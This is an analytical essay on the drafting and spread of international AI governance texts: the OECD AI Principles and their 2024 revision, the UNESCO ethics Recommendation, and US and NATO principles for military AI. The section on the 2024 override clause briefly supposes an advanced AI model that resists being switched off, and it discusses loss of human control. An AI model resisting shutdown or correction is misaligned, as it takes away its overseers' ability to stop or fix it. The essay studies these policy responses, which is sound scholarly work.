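Japan raised the subject first, in April 2016, when it hosted a meeting of information and communications ministers from the G7, a group of large rich democracies. Its own minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed that governments work towards common principles for AI research, and a panel under her ministry published a draft in July 2017. In *AI at the OECD*, Wyckoff (2019), the OECD official in charge of technology policy, took the G7 meeting as the start of his organisation's AI work. The OECD held a forum on AI later in 2016 and a conference, *AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies*, in October 2017.

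In May 2018 the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, where officials from communications and industry ministries meet, agreed to form an expert group and to prepare a draft Recommendation during 2019. Governments had therefore decided to have principles, and roughly when, before they appointed any experts, but they had not settled the content.

According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the expert group met in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in January 2019, and at a government summit in Dubai that February. The committee turned the group's proposal into a draft and approved it at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. Ministers adopted the Recommendation in May. Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, which were not OECD members, signed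 at the same time.

The committee approved the proposal about a month after the Dubai meeting, which left 36 governments little time to reopen the text. The officials in the expert group had probably already settled most of the difficult points. The group's chair, Wonki Min, was a Korean vice-minister who also chaired the committee that received the proposal. A Korean speaker at a 2021 ministerial event counted both posts among Korea's contributions to the Principles, as quoted in an OECD summary (2022).

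### The expert group's 55 members

The OECD's list of participants shows how the seats were divided.

| Seat | Members |
|---|---|
| National delegations (23 countries) | 31 |
| European Commission | 2 |
| Invited experts | 13 |
| Business | 4 |
| Trade unions | 2 |
| Civil society | 2 |
| Technical community | 1 |

Officials and their nominees thus had 33 of the 55 seats, though six of the national delegates worked at universities or research institutes. One of the six, Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo, had chaired the Japanese panel of 2017. Five of the invited experts worked for companies or commercial laboratories, among them Jack Clark of OpenAI and Verity Harding of DeepMind. Counting the four business seats, industry had nine people. Civil society had about four, if one counts the invited experts from the World Privacy Forum and the AI Initiative.

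USCIB, an American business association, reported that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had "actively shaped" the Recommendation. USCIB had reason to describe their role this way because it reports to paying members, and it did not identify any sentence that the companies had written or removed.

The membership list shows who had access, but not who spoke, who drafted or who changed anyone's mind. No defence ministry had a seat, and neither did the ICRC or the Chinese, Indian or any African government. The list also names the moderators of two subgroups. Javier Juárez Mojica, a Mexican telecoms regulator, and Marko Grobelnik, a Slovenian AI researcher, led the one on what AI is. Jim Kurose, an American computer scientist then working for the White House science office, and Nozha Boujemaa, a French computer scientist, led the one on the life cycle of an AI system, from design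 to retirement. The adopted Recommendation defines both, so influence is easiest to demonstrate for these four members, who are much less famous than those from OpenAI and DeepMind.

Clark's and Harding's presence did not bring the AI safety community's concerns into the 2019 Recommendation. The Future of Life Institute's Asilomar AI Principles, published in January 2017, had clauses on highly capable systems, human control and self-improving AI. The Recommendation includes a principle that AI should be safe in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, but it contains nothing about systems far more capable than those of the day, or about people losing control of them.

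### What the governments kept

The OECD published the group's work as *Scoping the OECD AI Principles* in November 2019, six months after ministers adopted the principles, so outsiders could not compare the group's text with the final one while governments were deciding. The adopted text kept the group's main structure, which Wyckoff summarised as five principles, four policy recommendations and one recommendation on international co-operation.

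The committee did shorten the experts' definition of AI. Both versions describe a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. The experts' version adds that the system does so by taking input from machines or people, perceiving an environment, abstracting what it perceives into a model, and using the model to formulate options. The US Congress later wrote this longer version, with only slight changes, into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. This is good evidence that the experts' work reached Congress separately from the Recommendation, which doesn't contain the added passage.

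In October 2018, while the OECD expert group was drafting its principles, The Public Voice, a civil society coalition run by the American privacy organisation EPIC, released the Universal Guidelines for AI. Several of the twelve principles in the Guidelines are outright obligations or prohibitions. Marc Rotenberg, EPIC's president, sat in the OECD expert group and also urged OECD governments to endorse the Guidelines. By then, according to EPIC, more than 200 experts and 50 NGOs supported them.

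The European Commission had its own High-Level Expert Group on AI, which began work in June 2018 with 52 members from civil society, academia and industry, according to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021). One of its tasks was to propose ethics guidelines. It published a draft in December 2018, between the second and third meetings of the OECD group, and the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. Boujemaa was vice-chair of the Commission's group, and two Commission officials sat in the OECD group, so ideas could easily pass between the two groups.

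| | Universal Guidelines, 2018 | EU guidelines, April 2019 | OECD, May 2019 | OECD, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human role in decisions | Right to a final decision by a person | Human agency and oversight | Capacity for human determination | Capacity for human agency and oversight |
| Stopping a system | Duty to terminate it if human control is lost | Checklist question about a stop button | Nothing | Override, repair or decommission, as appropriate |
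| Governments scoring their citizens | Prohibited | Listed as a critical concern | Nothing | Nothing |

The civil society coalition used the phrase "human determination" before the OECD did, and Rotenberg, who was present at the OECD discussions, may have brought it there. The OECD version is much weaker. The Guidelines gave individuals a right to human determination, while the OECD text lists it as one example of a safeguard and asks for safeguards "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of art", a qualification that appears four times in the five principles, with small variations. When governments revised the text in 2024, they replaced "human determination" with the EU group's phrase.

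The word "trustworthy" is harder to trace. The EU group put it in the title of its guidelines, but the OECD committee had already asked its experts in May 2018 for principles that would foster trust in AI. The two bodies differed over the word "ethics". *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD article on the 2024 revision, explains that the organisation preferred specific terms such as fairness and transparency because ethical beliefs vary between cultures. This choice also affected who counted as an expert, since a philosopher has a much stronger claim to advise on ethics guidelines than on a text whose preamble calls trustworthiness "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace".

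Ethicists did not get everything they wanted in the EU group either. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, complained in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that it had given way to industry. He had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, including autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and systems that people can no longer understand or control. Members from industry objected, and the final guidelines list "critical concerns" instead. This is Metzinger's side of the story, though the change in wording is visible. The EU's AI Act of 2024 later prohibited some kinds of social scoring, after elected politicians took up the idea.

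None of the principles was new by May 2019. *From What to How* (2019), a review of AI ethics tools, described the OECD Recommendation as the latest of more than 70 such documents in three years. G7 leaders had made twelve AI commitments in June 2018. The OECD added governments' signatures and a permanent staff to follow up.

### From the OECD to the G20 and beyond

The G20, which includes China, Russia, India and other large economies as well as the G7, took up the text within three weeks. Its trade and digital ministers met in Japan on 8 and 9 June 2019 and agreed on AI principles drawn from the OECD's. G20 leaders welcomed them in Osaka later that month. The ministers' statement supports the OECD's five principles, which are directed at AI developers, but only takes note of its five recommendations, which are directed at governments.

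Schmitt (2021), in *Mapping global AI governance*, counted the G20's adoption of a version of the Principles as a major achievement for the OECD, because it extended them to China and Russia. The adoption was quick, but Japan had opened the discussion in 2016, had two experts in the OECD group, and held the G20 presidency in 2019. Russia also had two experts in the group, so it already knew the text. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) pointed out that the G20 described its version as non-binding. The Chinese and Russian governments accepted a reference to "democratic values" but remained free to decide what it required.

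The Trump administration opposed most international rules for AI, but it had three people in the expert group and backed the principles in Paris. Next TV's *Trump Administration Backs International AI Stewardship Principles* reported that this was no surprise, because the text fit well with the American AI Initiative that President Trump had announced in February. Washington already wanted something close to a light, voluntary standard that protected incentives to innovate.

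The six non-members that signed in May 2019 had a different motive. They were all trying to join the OECD, and candidates show they are ready partly by accepting its standards. Colombia became a member in 2020 and Costa Rica in 2021. Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine had signed by December 2023. Countries did not need to take part in the drafting to sign, and Russia and the United Arab Emirates had not signed by then, although both had seats in the expert group and the Emirates hosted its last meeting.

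Saudi Arabia signed the OECD Recommendation in June 2025, bringing the number of non-member adherents to ten, according to the Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). Together with the OECD's members, that makes 48 countries. Adding the five G20 countries that accepted only the G20 version brings the total to 53, still short of Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of about 64 states. An absolute monarchy's adherence to a text about democratic values also fits Acharya's point that governments adapt the norms they import.

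### A definition that crossed borders

The strongest evidence that the OECD influenced binding law is its definition of an AI system. Such a definition determines which products a law covers, so lawmakers argue about it at length. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023 to describe an AI system as a machine that infers from its input how to produce a result, such as a prediction, a recommendation, a decision or "content". The system's objectives may be "explicit or implicit". "Content" covers generative AI, which produces text and images, and "implicit" covers systems whose objectives nobody has written down. The revision also restored input and inference, which the committee had cut from the experts' description in 2019.

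The EU's AI Act defines AI in nearly the same words as the OECD, and so does the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, opened for signature in September 2024. The OECD says the United States and the United Nations also use its definition in rules or guidance. Documents might share general words such as "transparency" by coincidence, but this wording is too specific and too similar for that.

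The OECD also borrowed from the EU. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act, which used the phrases "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments". The OECD adopted those words five months later. It said that a "window of opportunity" had opened in 2023, and one of the changes was meant to match other international processes. European officials and OECD delegates were often the same people, and they were largely drafting a single definition in two places. An organisation in that position has influence because it gives governments a place to agree on wording before they legislate, rather than because it persuades them to regulate.

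### Did national strategies follow from the Principles?

Five years after the Recommendation was adopted, the OECD (2024) reported to its ministers on how governments had used it. Of the 46 adherents at the time, 41 had a national AI strategy and three more were writing one. In 2017 only a few countries had one. OECD staff compared the strategies with the Principles and found that most covered the same themes, such as inclusive growth, human-centred values, research funding and training. The OECD took this as a sign that governments were carrying out the Recommendation.

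Timing makes it difficult to credit the Principles for similar national strategies. Canada published its strategy in 2017 and France in March 2018, and the people running both had seats in the expert group, so the Principles probably drew on those strategies rather than the reverse. The themes are also so broad that a government would struggle to write an AI strategy without them. China's 2017 national plan and India's 2018 strategy both dealt with research and skills before the OECD adopted the Principles.

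A fairer test would compare adherents with other countries, and the OECD's database allows a rough version of this. In January 2024 it held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. The adherents and the European Union had reported 850 of them, about 18 each, compared with about seven for each of the others. The gap may reflect wealth more than the Principles, because rich countries have more AI policies and more officials free to report them. The OECD collects the data by asking national contact points twice a year to describe their own governments' work.

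Several adherents, including Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye, told the OECD that their strategies drew on the Principles. Lithuania and Korea are weaker evidence of influence, because Lithuania published its strategy in spring 2019, before ministers adopted the Recommendation, and Korea had chaired the drafting. There is more convincing evidence outside the strategies. Britain's 2023 principles for its regulators closely follow the OECD's headings on safety, transparency, fairness and accountability, and the US standards agency NIST used an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems in its framework for managing AI risk. The Principles seem to have given officials a common vocabulary and a respectable source to cite, but most of these governments would probably have had AI strategies without them.

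### The 2024 clause on overriding AI systems

Ministers revised the Principles again in May 2024. They added passages on misinformation, misuse and the environment, and moved the duties to keep records and manage risks into the principle on accountability. They also added a clause to the principle on safety. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* now provides that if AI systems risk causing undue harm or show undesired behaviour, mechanisms should exist for people to override, repair or safely decommission them.

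The OECD's 2024 review proposed this clause "in light of discussions" on the risk of humans losing control over AI systems, and named Britain's November 2023 summit, where the AI safety community was prominent. The idea was older. The civil society coalition had proposed a duty to terminate uncontrollable systems in 2018, and the EU's experts had asked developers about a stop button in 2019. Governments left the idea out of the first Recommendation and added it after heads of government had discussed loss of control in public. The safety researchers' concern did influence a text that most of the world's large economies have signed, but they cannot take all the credit, because that discussion might never have happened without ChatGPT.

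It changed the text only a little. The clause applies "as appropriate" and does not specify who must build the mechanisms, whereas the accountability principle assigns duties to "AI actors", the organisations and people who develop or run the systems. The clause covers both a faulty welfare algorithm and an advanced model that resists being switched off. The OECD does not describe it as a response to extreme risk. *Evolving with innovation* contrasts the Principles' attention to tangible risks with "hypothetical scenarios", which the OECD studies separately. Governments can accept the clause whether they worry about loss of control or consider it far-fetched, which helps to explain why it passed.

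### How central is the OECD?

Schmitt surveyed the main international efforts on AI and sorted them by whether states or international organisations led them and whether they used existing institutions or created new ones. He found the field fragmented, with several centres, but concluded that it "gravitates around" the OECD. The G20 had endorsed the OECD's Principles. The Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France had promoted, made them its foundation and put its secretariat at the OECD in 2020. The OECD also ran a database of national policies and a standing network of experts. It had no power to regulate, so its influence rested on its reputation for expertise and its ability to bring officials together.

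The careers of the 2018 experts support this picture. When the OECD launched its standing network in February 2020, Adam Murray of the US State Department, a member of the original group, chaired the network, and Kurose presented the original group's work on the AI life cycle. Haas suggested looking for names that recur in this way. In 2022 the governments created a permanent working party on AI, which prepared the 2024 revision. But the people who stayed involved were mostly officials and OECD staff. They share a method of agreeing on non-binding principles, collecting data and comparing policies, which had worked for the OECD in its 1980 privacy guidelines. An epistemic community would also need a shared causal theory of what makes AI dangerous, which they lack.

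Scholars who admire the OECD's role sometimes have ties to it. Erdélyi and Goldsmith's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) called it a successful global standard-setter, and Olivia Erdélyi had held New Zealand's seat in the expert group. Schmitt had no such seat, but he chose not to examine the content of the initiatives he mapped, so his evidence shows that other institutions refer to the OECD but shows much less about whether anyone builds or uses AI differently as a result.

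The more serious objection is that much of the world was missing. Schmitt himself noted that most of these initiatives sidelined China, one of the two leading AI powers. Of the 23 countries in the expert group, Mexico was the only one from Latin America, and none was poor. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), a paper on countries outside the rich West, listed people from Bangladesh, Ghana, Kenya, Nepal, Nigeria and many similar countries at the launch of the Universal Guidelines. That civil society text had a wider range of people behind it but far less effect on governments.

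Any country may sign the OECD AI Principles, and Brazil, Egypt and Peru have done so. But non-members that sign accept a text that others wrote, and only OECD members sit on the Council that adopts revisions. China and most African states first got a vote on a general AI standard in 2021, when UNESCO adopted its own recommendation.

The OECD has since expanded participation in its AI work. It merged with the Global Partnership on AI in July 2024, which brought in India, Senegal and Serbia. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined the partnership in February 2026, bringing its membership to 46 countries and the European Union, but not China or Russia. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, new applicants must adhere to the Recommendation before joining and pay €20,000 a year. The OECD also released guidance for companies on managing AI risks in February 2026.

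## The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

On 23 November 2021, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Like the OECD AI Principles, it is not binding, but it is much longer, with four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas that range from gender to mental health. Officials held most of the seats in the OECD's expert group, and governments approved the result within weeks. UNESCO instead appointed independent experts, many of them ethicists, and then gave governments nine months to rewrite the experts' draft.

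### The 24 experts and their draft

The idea for the Recommendation came from UNESCO's own ethics advisers, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST). COMEST studied AI in 2019 and pointed out that no global instrument covered the field, according to UP' Magazine's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. That November the member states asked for a draft within two years, and in March 2020 Director-General Audrey Azoulay appointed 24 experts from all of UNESCO's regions.

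| Expert | Country | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem (chair) | South Africa | Philosophy |
| Julie Owono | Cameroon | Law and internet freedom |
| Jean-Philbert Nsengimana | Rwanda | Former technology minister |
| Fatima Roumate | Morocco | International law |
| Latifa Al-Abdulkarim | Saudi Arabia | AI and law |
| Catherine Tessier | France | Autonomous systems |
| Edson Prestes | Brazil | Robotics |
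| Yi Zeng | China | AI research and ethics |

Ruttkamp-Bloem was also a member of COMEST, according to IAEA's *Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem* (2020), so a member of the body that proposed the instrument was in charge of drafting it. UNESCO's bioethics staff supported the group and, before its first meeting, circulated UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), which suggested a structure and contents.

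The experts worked online for six weeks and finished a first version in May 2020. UNESCO then collected more than 800 responses through a public website and held regional meetings and citizens' workshops with about 1,000 participants. Together these produced over 50,000 comments. The experts revised the text and sent UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) to governments in September.

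The experts' text included one concern of AI safety researchers for less than four months. UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (May 2020) called for continuous research on the risks of different ways to "realize long-term AI", in order "to avoid catastrophic harms". By September, the experts had cut both phrases and kept only general support for research on safety and security. They made this change themselves, before governments had sent written comments. The original sentence may have come from Zeng, who had helped write the 2019 Beijing AI Principles. Those principles called for continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

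### What the OECD text lacked

The OECD's 2019 Recommendation dealt with gender inequality and the natural environment in a single sentence about beneficial uses of AI. UNESCO's experts gave each its own policy area. They recommended that governments set aside public money for programmes that bring women and girls into AI, and that they assess the carbon footprint, energy use and raw materials behind AI systems. A third policy area, on data, covered people's ability to see and erase their personal data and the use of data for targeted advertising.

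Some of the new material can be traced to its source. The experts proposed treating data as a "digital commons", and credited the idea to a UN panel on digital co-operation that had reported in 2019 and had included Prestes. Another passage describes every human as part of a greater whole. When Britain asked during the negotiations where this came from, the answer, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), was Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people. This was an exception, since ideas about AI ethics had mostly spread from rich countries to poor ones. Governments kept the passage but replaced the experts' word "harmony" with "peaceful, just and interconnected societies".

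### What governments changed

By the end of 2020, 48 member states had sent written comments, and UNESCO's staff spent two months working them into the text. "Technical and legal experts" nominated by governments then negotiated it online in April and June 2021. About 300 people from 102 member states and 49 observers took part. The first session covered so little that the chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, arranged another 40 hours of consultations between the sessions, at which delegates went through more than 300 amendments.

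| Passage | Experts' draft, September 2020 | Adopted text, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Nothing | AI should not be used for either |
| Sexual orientation and gender identity | Listed among the grounds for equal dignity | Not listed; "any other grounds" |
| Decisions based on AI | A right to be aware of them | People "should be fully informed" |
| AI that does disproportionate environmental harm | Choose efficient methods | Do not use it |
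| Monopolies | Prevent them | Prevent abuse of market dominance |
| International legal framework | States should develop one | Nothing |
| How states apply the text | "Appropriate steps" | Appropriate steps "on a voluntary basis" |

The best-known sentence in the Recommendation, the one against social scoring and mass surveillance, was not in the draft that the experts sent to governments. It had been added by 25 June 2021, when negotiators approved UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021). A government, the staff or a later adviser could have added it. The idea was already familiar, since civil society groups had called for a ban on scoring in 2018. The rapporteur recorded objections from Russia, Iran, Singapore and others on many points, but none to this sentence, and did not name China as objecting to anything.

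The list of grounds for equal treatment was more contentious. The experts had written that human dignity does not depend on sex, religion, disability, sexual orientation, gender identity and several other characteristics. Delegates could not agree on the list in April, sent it to a working group, rejected the result and returned to it in the summer. The final version adds race, colour and descent and omits sexual orientation and gender identity. The phrase "any other grounds" allows readers to include them without requiring governments that object to accept a text that names them. Russia also wanted to remove "gender diversity" from the passage on AI research, but the other delegations refused.

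The experts' draft gave people a "right to be aware" when a decision is made with AI. Several governments did not want to recognise rights beyond those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so the adopted text provides instead that people should be aware. The adopted paragraph also covers decisions that AI merely informs, and adds that people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision affecting their rights and put their case to a member of staff who can correct it. A person treated unfairly by an automated benefits system might well prefer the adopted version, though neither is enforceable.

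Governments also limited the role of ethics. Some delegates feared that ethical principles might replace human rights law or suggest that it was out of date. Ruttkamp-Bloem assured them that nobody intended this, but they insisted on a clear hierarchy with human rights law at the top. The experts had written that ethical values can "powerfully shape" legal norms and give guidance where the law is unclear. The lawyers' framing prevailed, as it had in Geneva, and the adopted text states that these values "can help develop" such norms.

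UNESCO delegates went further on lethal decisions than states have in the Geneva weapons talks, adding that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. Russia, a UNESCO member, accepted this. The concession was easy because the Recommendation applies only within UNESCO's mandate, which does not include weapons, and because delegates had replaced "weaponization" with "dual use" in the list of ethical issues.

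Russia proposed the words "on a voluntary basis". Other governments thought the phrase unnecessary in a non-binding text but accepted it, then cited it as a reason not to weaken the next paragraph, which concerns companies.

### What counting principles can show

By the time UNESCO's experts met, researchers had compared dozens of AI ethics documents. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, ethicists at ETH Zurich, published *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* in 2019. They searched the web systematically, found 84 documents in languages they could read, and coded them by theme. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. The documents also differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered and who should act on it.

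For *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center hand-coded 36 prominent documents and sorted 47 principles into eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in every document, privacy and accountability each in 97%, and human control of technology in 69%. More recent documents tended to cover all eight themes, which the team took as a sign that the field was converging on a common core.

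Both studies show that many people were using the same vocabulary by 2019, but they can't show who got it from whom, and neither team set out to do so. Shared words may come from a common source, such as human rights law or medical ethics, or from a person who worked on both texts. The order of publication doesn't help much either, since groups often circulate drafts for months before publishing.

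It is hard to tell which expert communities shaped UNESCO's text. Its principle of "human oversight and determination" joins a phrase from the EU's expert group to one that both the OECD and a civil society coalition had used. The September draft named the EU and OECD texts in its preamble, but governments wanted to avoid long lists and moved these references to an annex of the meeting report, so they do not appear in the adopted text. People also moved between the organisations. A UNESCO assistant director-general had sat in the OECD group as an invited expert, and Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw the UNESCO process from mid-2020, had previously been the OECD's chief of staff.

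Themes that were rare in earlier AI ethics documents are better evidence of who influenced UNESCO's text than common ones. Jobin and her colleagues found sustainability in only 14 of their 84 documents and solidarity in 6, whereas both are prominent in UNESCO's text. More than a third of the documents came from the United States and Britain, and no African or South American country had issued one on its own. This is consistent with the view that a wider choice of experts changed the contents, but does not prove it, because UNESCO had already adopted declarations on climate ethics and on future generations, and its staff might have raised these themes with any group.

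### Ethicists as a community

AI ethicists share values but differ on what would count as evidence. Some study harms they can measure. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. They attributed the gap to having too few darker-skinned women in the data, which companies could try to remedy. Such researchers come close to Haas's definition of an epistemic community, because better results would change their conclusions.

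For philosophers who argue from dignity, by contrast, an accurate surveillance system may be worse than an inaccurate one. Human rights lawyers judge AI by treaties and court rulings. All three kinds of specialist could agree to the UNESCO draft without agreeing on why AI is dangerous, and some other participants were former officials or engineers. The group is better described as a coalition with an institutional home. When delegates struck the names of partner organisations from the Recommendation, they kept COMEST and UNESCO's two bioethics committees, so the ethicists' own institutions remained in the text.

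Several members continued to work in the same field, as Haas would expect of influential experts. Ruttkamp-Bloem, Zeng and Al-Abdulkarim all joined the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI in 2023 (United Nations, *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*).

### Wide membership and cheap promises

The Recommendation had the support of more governments than any earlier AI text. The most important government missing was the United States, home of most of the leading AI companies, which had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and attended the negotiations as an observer. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026. The United States did back the OECD Principles, but China accepted only a G20 version of them.

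UNESCO puts the Recommendation into practice mainly through readiness assessments. A national team works with UNESCO to review a country's laws, society, economy, research and technical infrastructure, and then recommends reforms. The experts had offered this help to all member states, but governments changed the wording to "interested" member states. Russia still objected that evaluation was not UNESCO's job. By mid-2025, UNESCO counted more than 70 countries that were carrying out or had completed an assessment. This count is a better measure of the norm's spread than a consensus vote, and it is slightly above Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of about 64 states. But some of the assessments are unfinished, and a country can complete one without changing a law.

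Critics say that adopting ethics principles commits governments to almost nothing. Within days of the vote, IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that some of the states that had just rejected mass surveillance were known to practise it. Ramos did not name any country when she explained the ban to the press, according to South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued more generally in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that medicine can work from broad principles because doctors have a duty to their patients, a long professional tradition, tested ways of applying the principles and legal penalties for ignoring them, while AI developers have little of this. A 2018 study by Andrew McNamara and colleagues provides some experimental support. It asked 63 students and 105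 software developers to decide a set of ethical dilemmas, and telling them to consider their profession's code of ethics made no detectable difference to their answers.

Defenders reply that a voluntary text can still help people who want binding rules. Global Partners Digital's *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) acknowledged that many states had stressed its voluntary nature, but expected it to carry considerable weight as a negotiated standard. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch's *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021) praised the passages on surveillance, resource use and the rights of affected people, which it found missing from the EU's draft AI Act. The final Act of 2024 requires makers of general-purpose models to document energy use and gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. European politicians and campaigners had pushed for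 both, and might have won them without UNESCO.

The defenders' argument is stronger for countries that had few AI rules of their own. Chile was the first country to complete a readiness assessment, and in May 2024 its government updated the national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress. UNESCO counts both as results of its work. The bill sorts AI systems into risk levels much as the EU's AI Act does, so the assessment may have had more influence on the decision to legislate than on the content of the bill.

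## Defence officials and the rules for responsible military AI

Defence officials wrote most of the rules that armed forces have for AI. The OECD and UNESCO did not set out to write rules for armed forces, and the EU's AI Act exempts military systems. The officials start from the premise that armed forces may use AI, including in weapons, as long as they do so responsibly, whereas the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots holds that some weapons should never exist. This position began with a Pentagon directive in 2012, and by 2024 about 60 states had endorsed some version of it. The officials who first set it out, unlike the ICRC's lawyers, worked inside the government of a leading military power.

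### The Pentagon's directive on autonomy

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who worked on policy at the Pentagon, led the group that drafted its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. It was the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). The directive's stated aim was to make failures that cause "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. Scharre's group thus treated autonomy mainly as a safety problem that engineers and commanders could manage with better design, testing and supervision.

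The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) requires realistic testing as well as "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". For the most autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's heads of policy and procurement and the country's top military officer must approve a project before development and again before troops receive the weapon. Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected do not need this review. Nor do supervised defences against incoming missiles, as long as they do not select people as targets. The directive thus treats human targets as a special case, as the ICRC later did, but it imposes an extra review rather than a ban.

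American officials have never given "appropriate" a fixed meaning. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, they said that no single level of human judgement suits every situation. Opponents of autonomous weapons had seen the risk as soon as the policy appeared. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, wrote for ICRAC that the policy looked at first like "a stony rejection" of a ban, because it presumed that the United States would develop and use these weapons.

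The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 and kept the clause. One official called the update "a clarification, not a major change", according to a Department of Defense news article. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new version left the old ambiguities in place and made it easier to keep developing autonomous weapons.

### From the Pentagon's principles to NATO's

The directive covers weapons, but armed forces also use AI to analyse images, plan supplies and recommend decisions. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's software to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. The Pentagon needed such engineers, so it had a reason to publish principles that was largely unrelated to the Geneva talks.

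The US Department of Defense asked the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, to propose ethical principles for military AI. The board spent 15 months consulting AI researchers, retired officers, lawyers, companies and arms control campaigners, and held public sessions at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford universities. Heather Roff, who had co-written Article 36's 2016 paper on meaningful human control, advised on the principles. The board finished in October 2019. In February 2020 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, adopted five principles under the board's headings: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

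NATO defence ministers agreed on six principles in October 2021, and the US State Department launched a Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023, which it revised that November. The four texts share a lot of wording.

| Subject | Board, 2019 | Pentagon, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | Declaration, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people must exercise | "appropriate levels of judgment" | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | "appropriate care" |
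| Purpose of a system | "explicit, well-defined domain of use" | "explicit, well-defined uses" | "explicit, well-defined use cases" | "explicit, well-defined uses" |
| Qualities to test | Safety, security, robustness | Safety, security, effectiveness | Safety, security, robustness | Safety, security, effectiveness |
| Unintended bias | Avoid | Minimise | Minimise | Minimise |
| A system that misbehaves | Disengage or deactivate | Disengage or deactivate | Disengage or deactivate | Disengage or deactivate |
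| International law | Not a separate principle | Not a separate principle | A separate principle | Legal reviews and similar steps |

NATO almost certainly took the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from the Pentagon, since two drafting teams would be unlikely to choose the same words independently. The Defense Innovation Board had earlier adapted the wording from the 2012 directive, dropping "over the use of force" and applying it to all military AI. NATO's term "robustness" appears in the board's report but not in the Pentagon's final text, though the OECD Principles also use it. NATO added explainability, a standard theme in civilian AI ethics. It also made lawfulness, including compliance with human rights law, its first principle, whereas the Americans had treated the law of war as already binding.

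The Pentagon accepted the board's structure but softened some of its wording. The board had wanted people to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as for their development and use, but Esper's version leaves out "outcomes". It also omits the board's reference to "escalatory" behaviour, meaning behaviour that could widen a conflict, which had particularly concerned the security analysts.

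Alliance politics may explain NATO's choice better than expert advice does. The United States is by far NATO's strongest member, and allies that fight together need compatible rules. But analysts did move between research and alliance policymaking. Zoe Stanley-Lockman had compared allies' approaches to military AI ethics for a Washington think tank. She was working in NATO's innovation unit when ministers adopted the principles, and she co-wrote NATO's public explanation of them.

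### The Political Declaration

The State Department launched the Political Declaration at a summit in The Hague. Under it, states should review the legality of their systems, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train operators to resist automation bias, and test systems throughout their life cycles. By the end of 2024, nearly 60 states had endorsed it.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities, promoted the Declaration and had worked on the 2023 directive. In 2021 he and Scharre, who had moved to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, published a study of voluntary steps, such as sharing information, that rivals could take to reduce the danger of accidents with military AI. Like the nuclear strategists in Adler's history, both worked in government as well as in research. They also shared a causal belief,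 that untested systems and misread intentions could start or widen a war, and a policy based on it. They come closer to Haas's definition of an epistemic community than defence officials in general, many of whom simply want better weapons.

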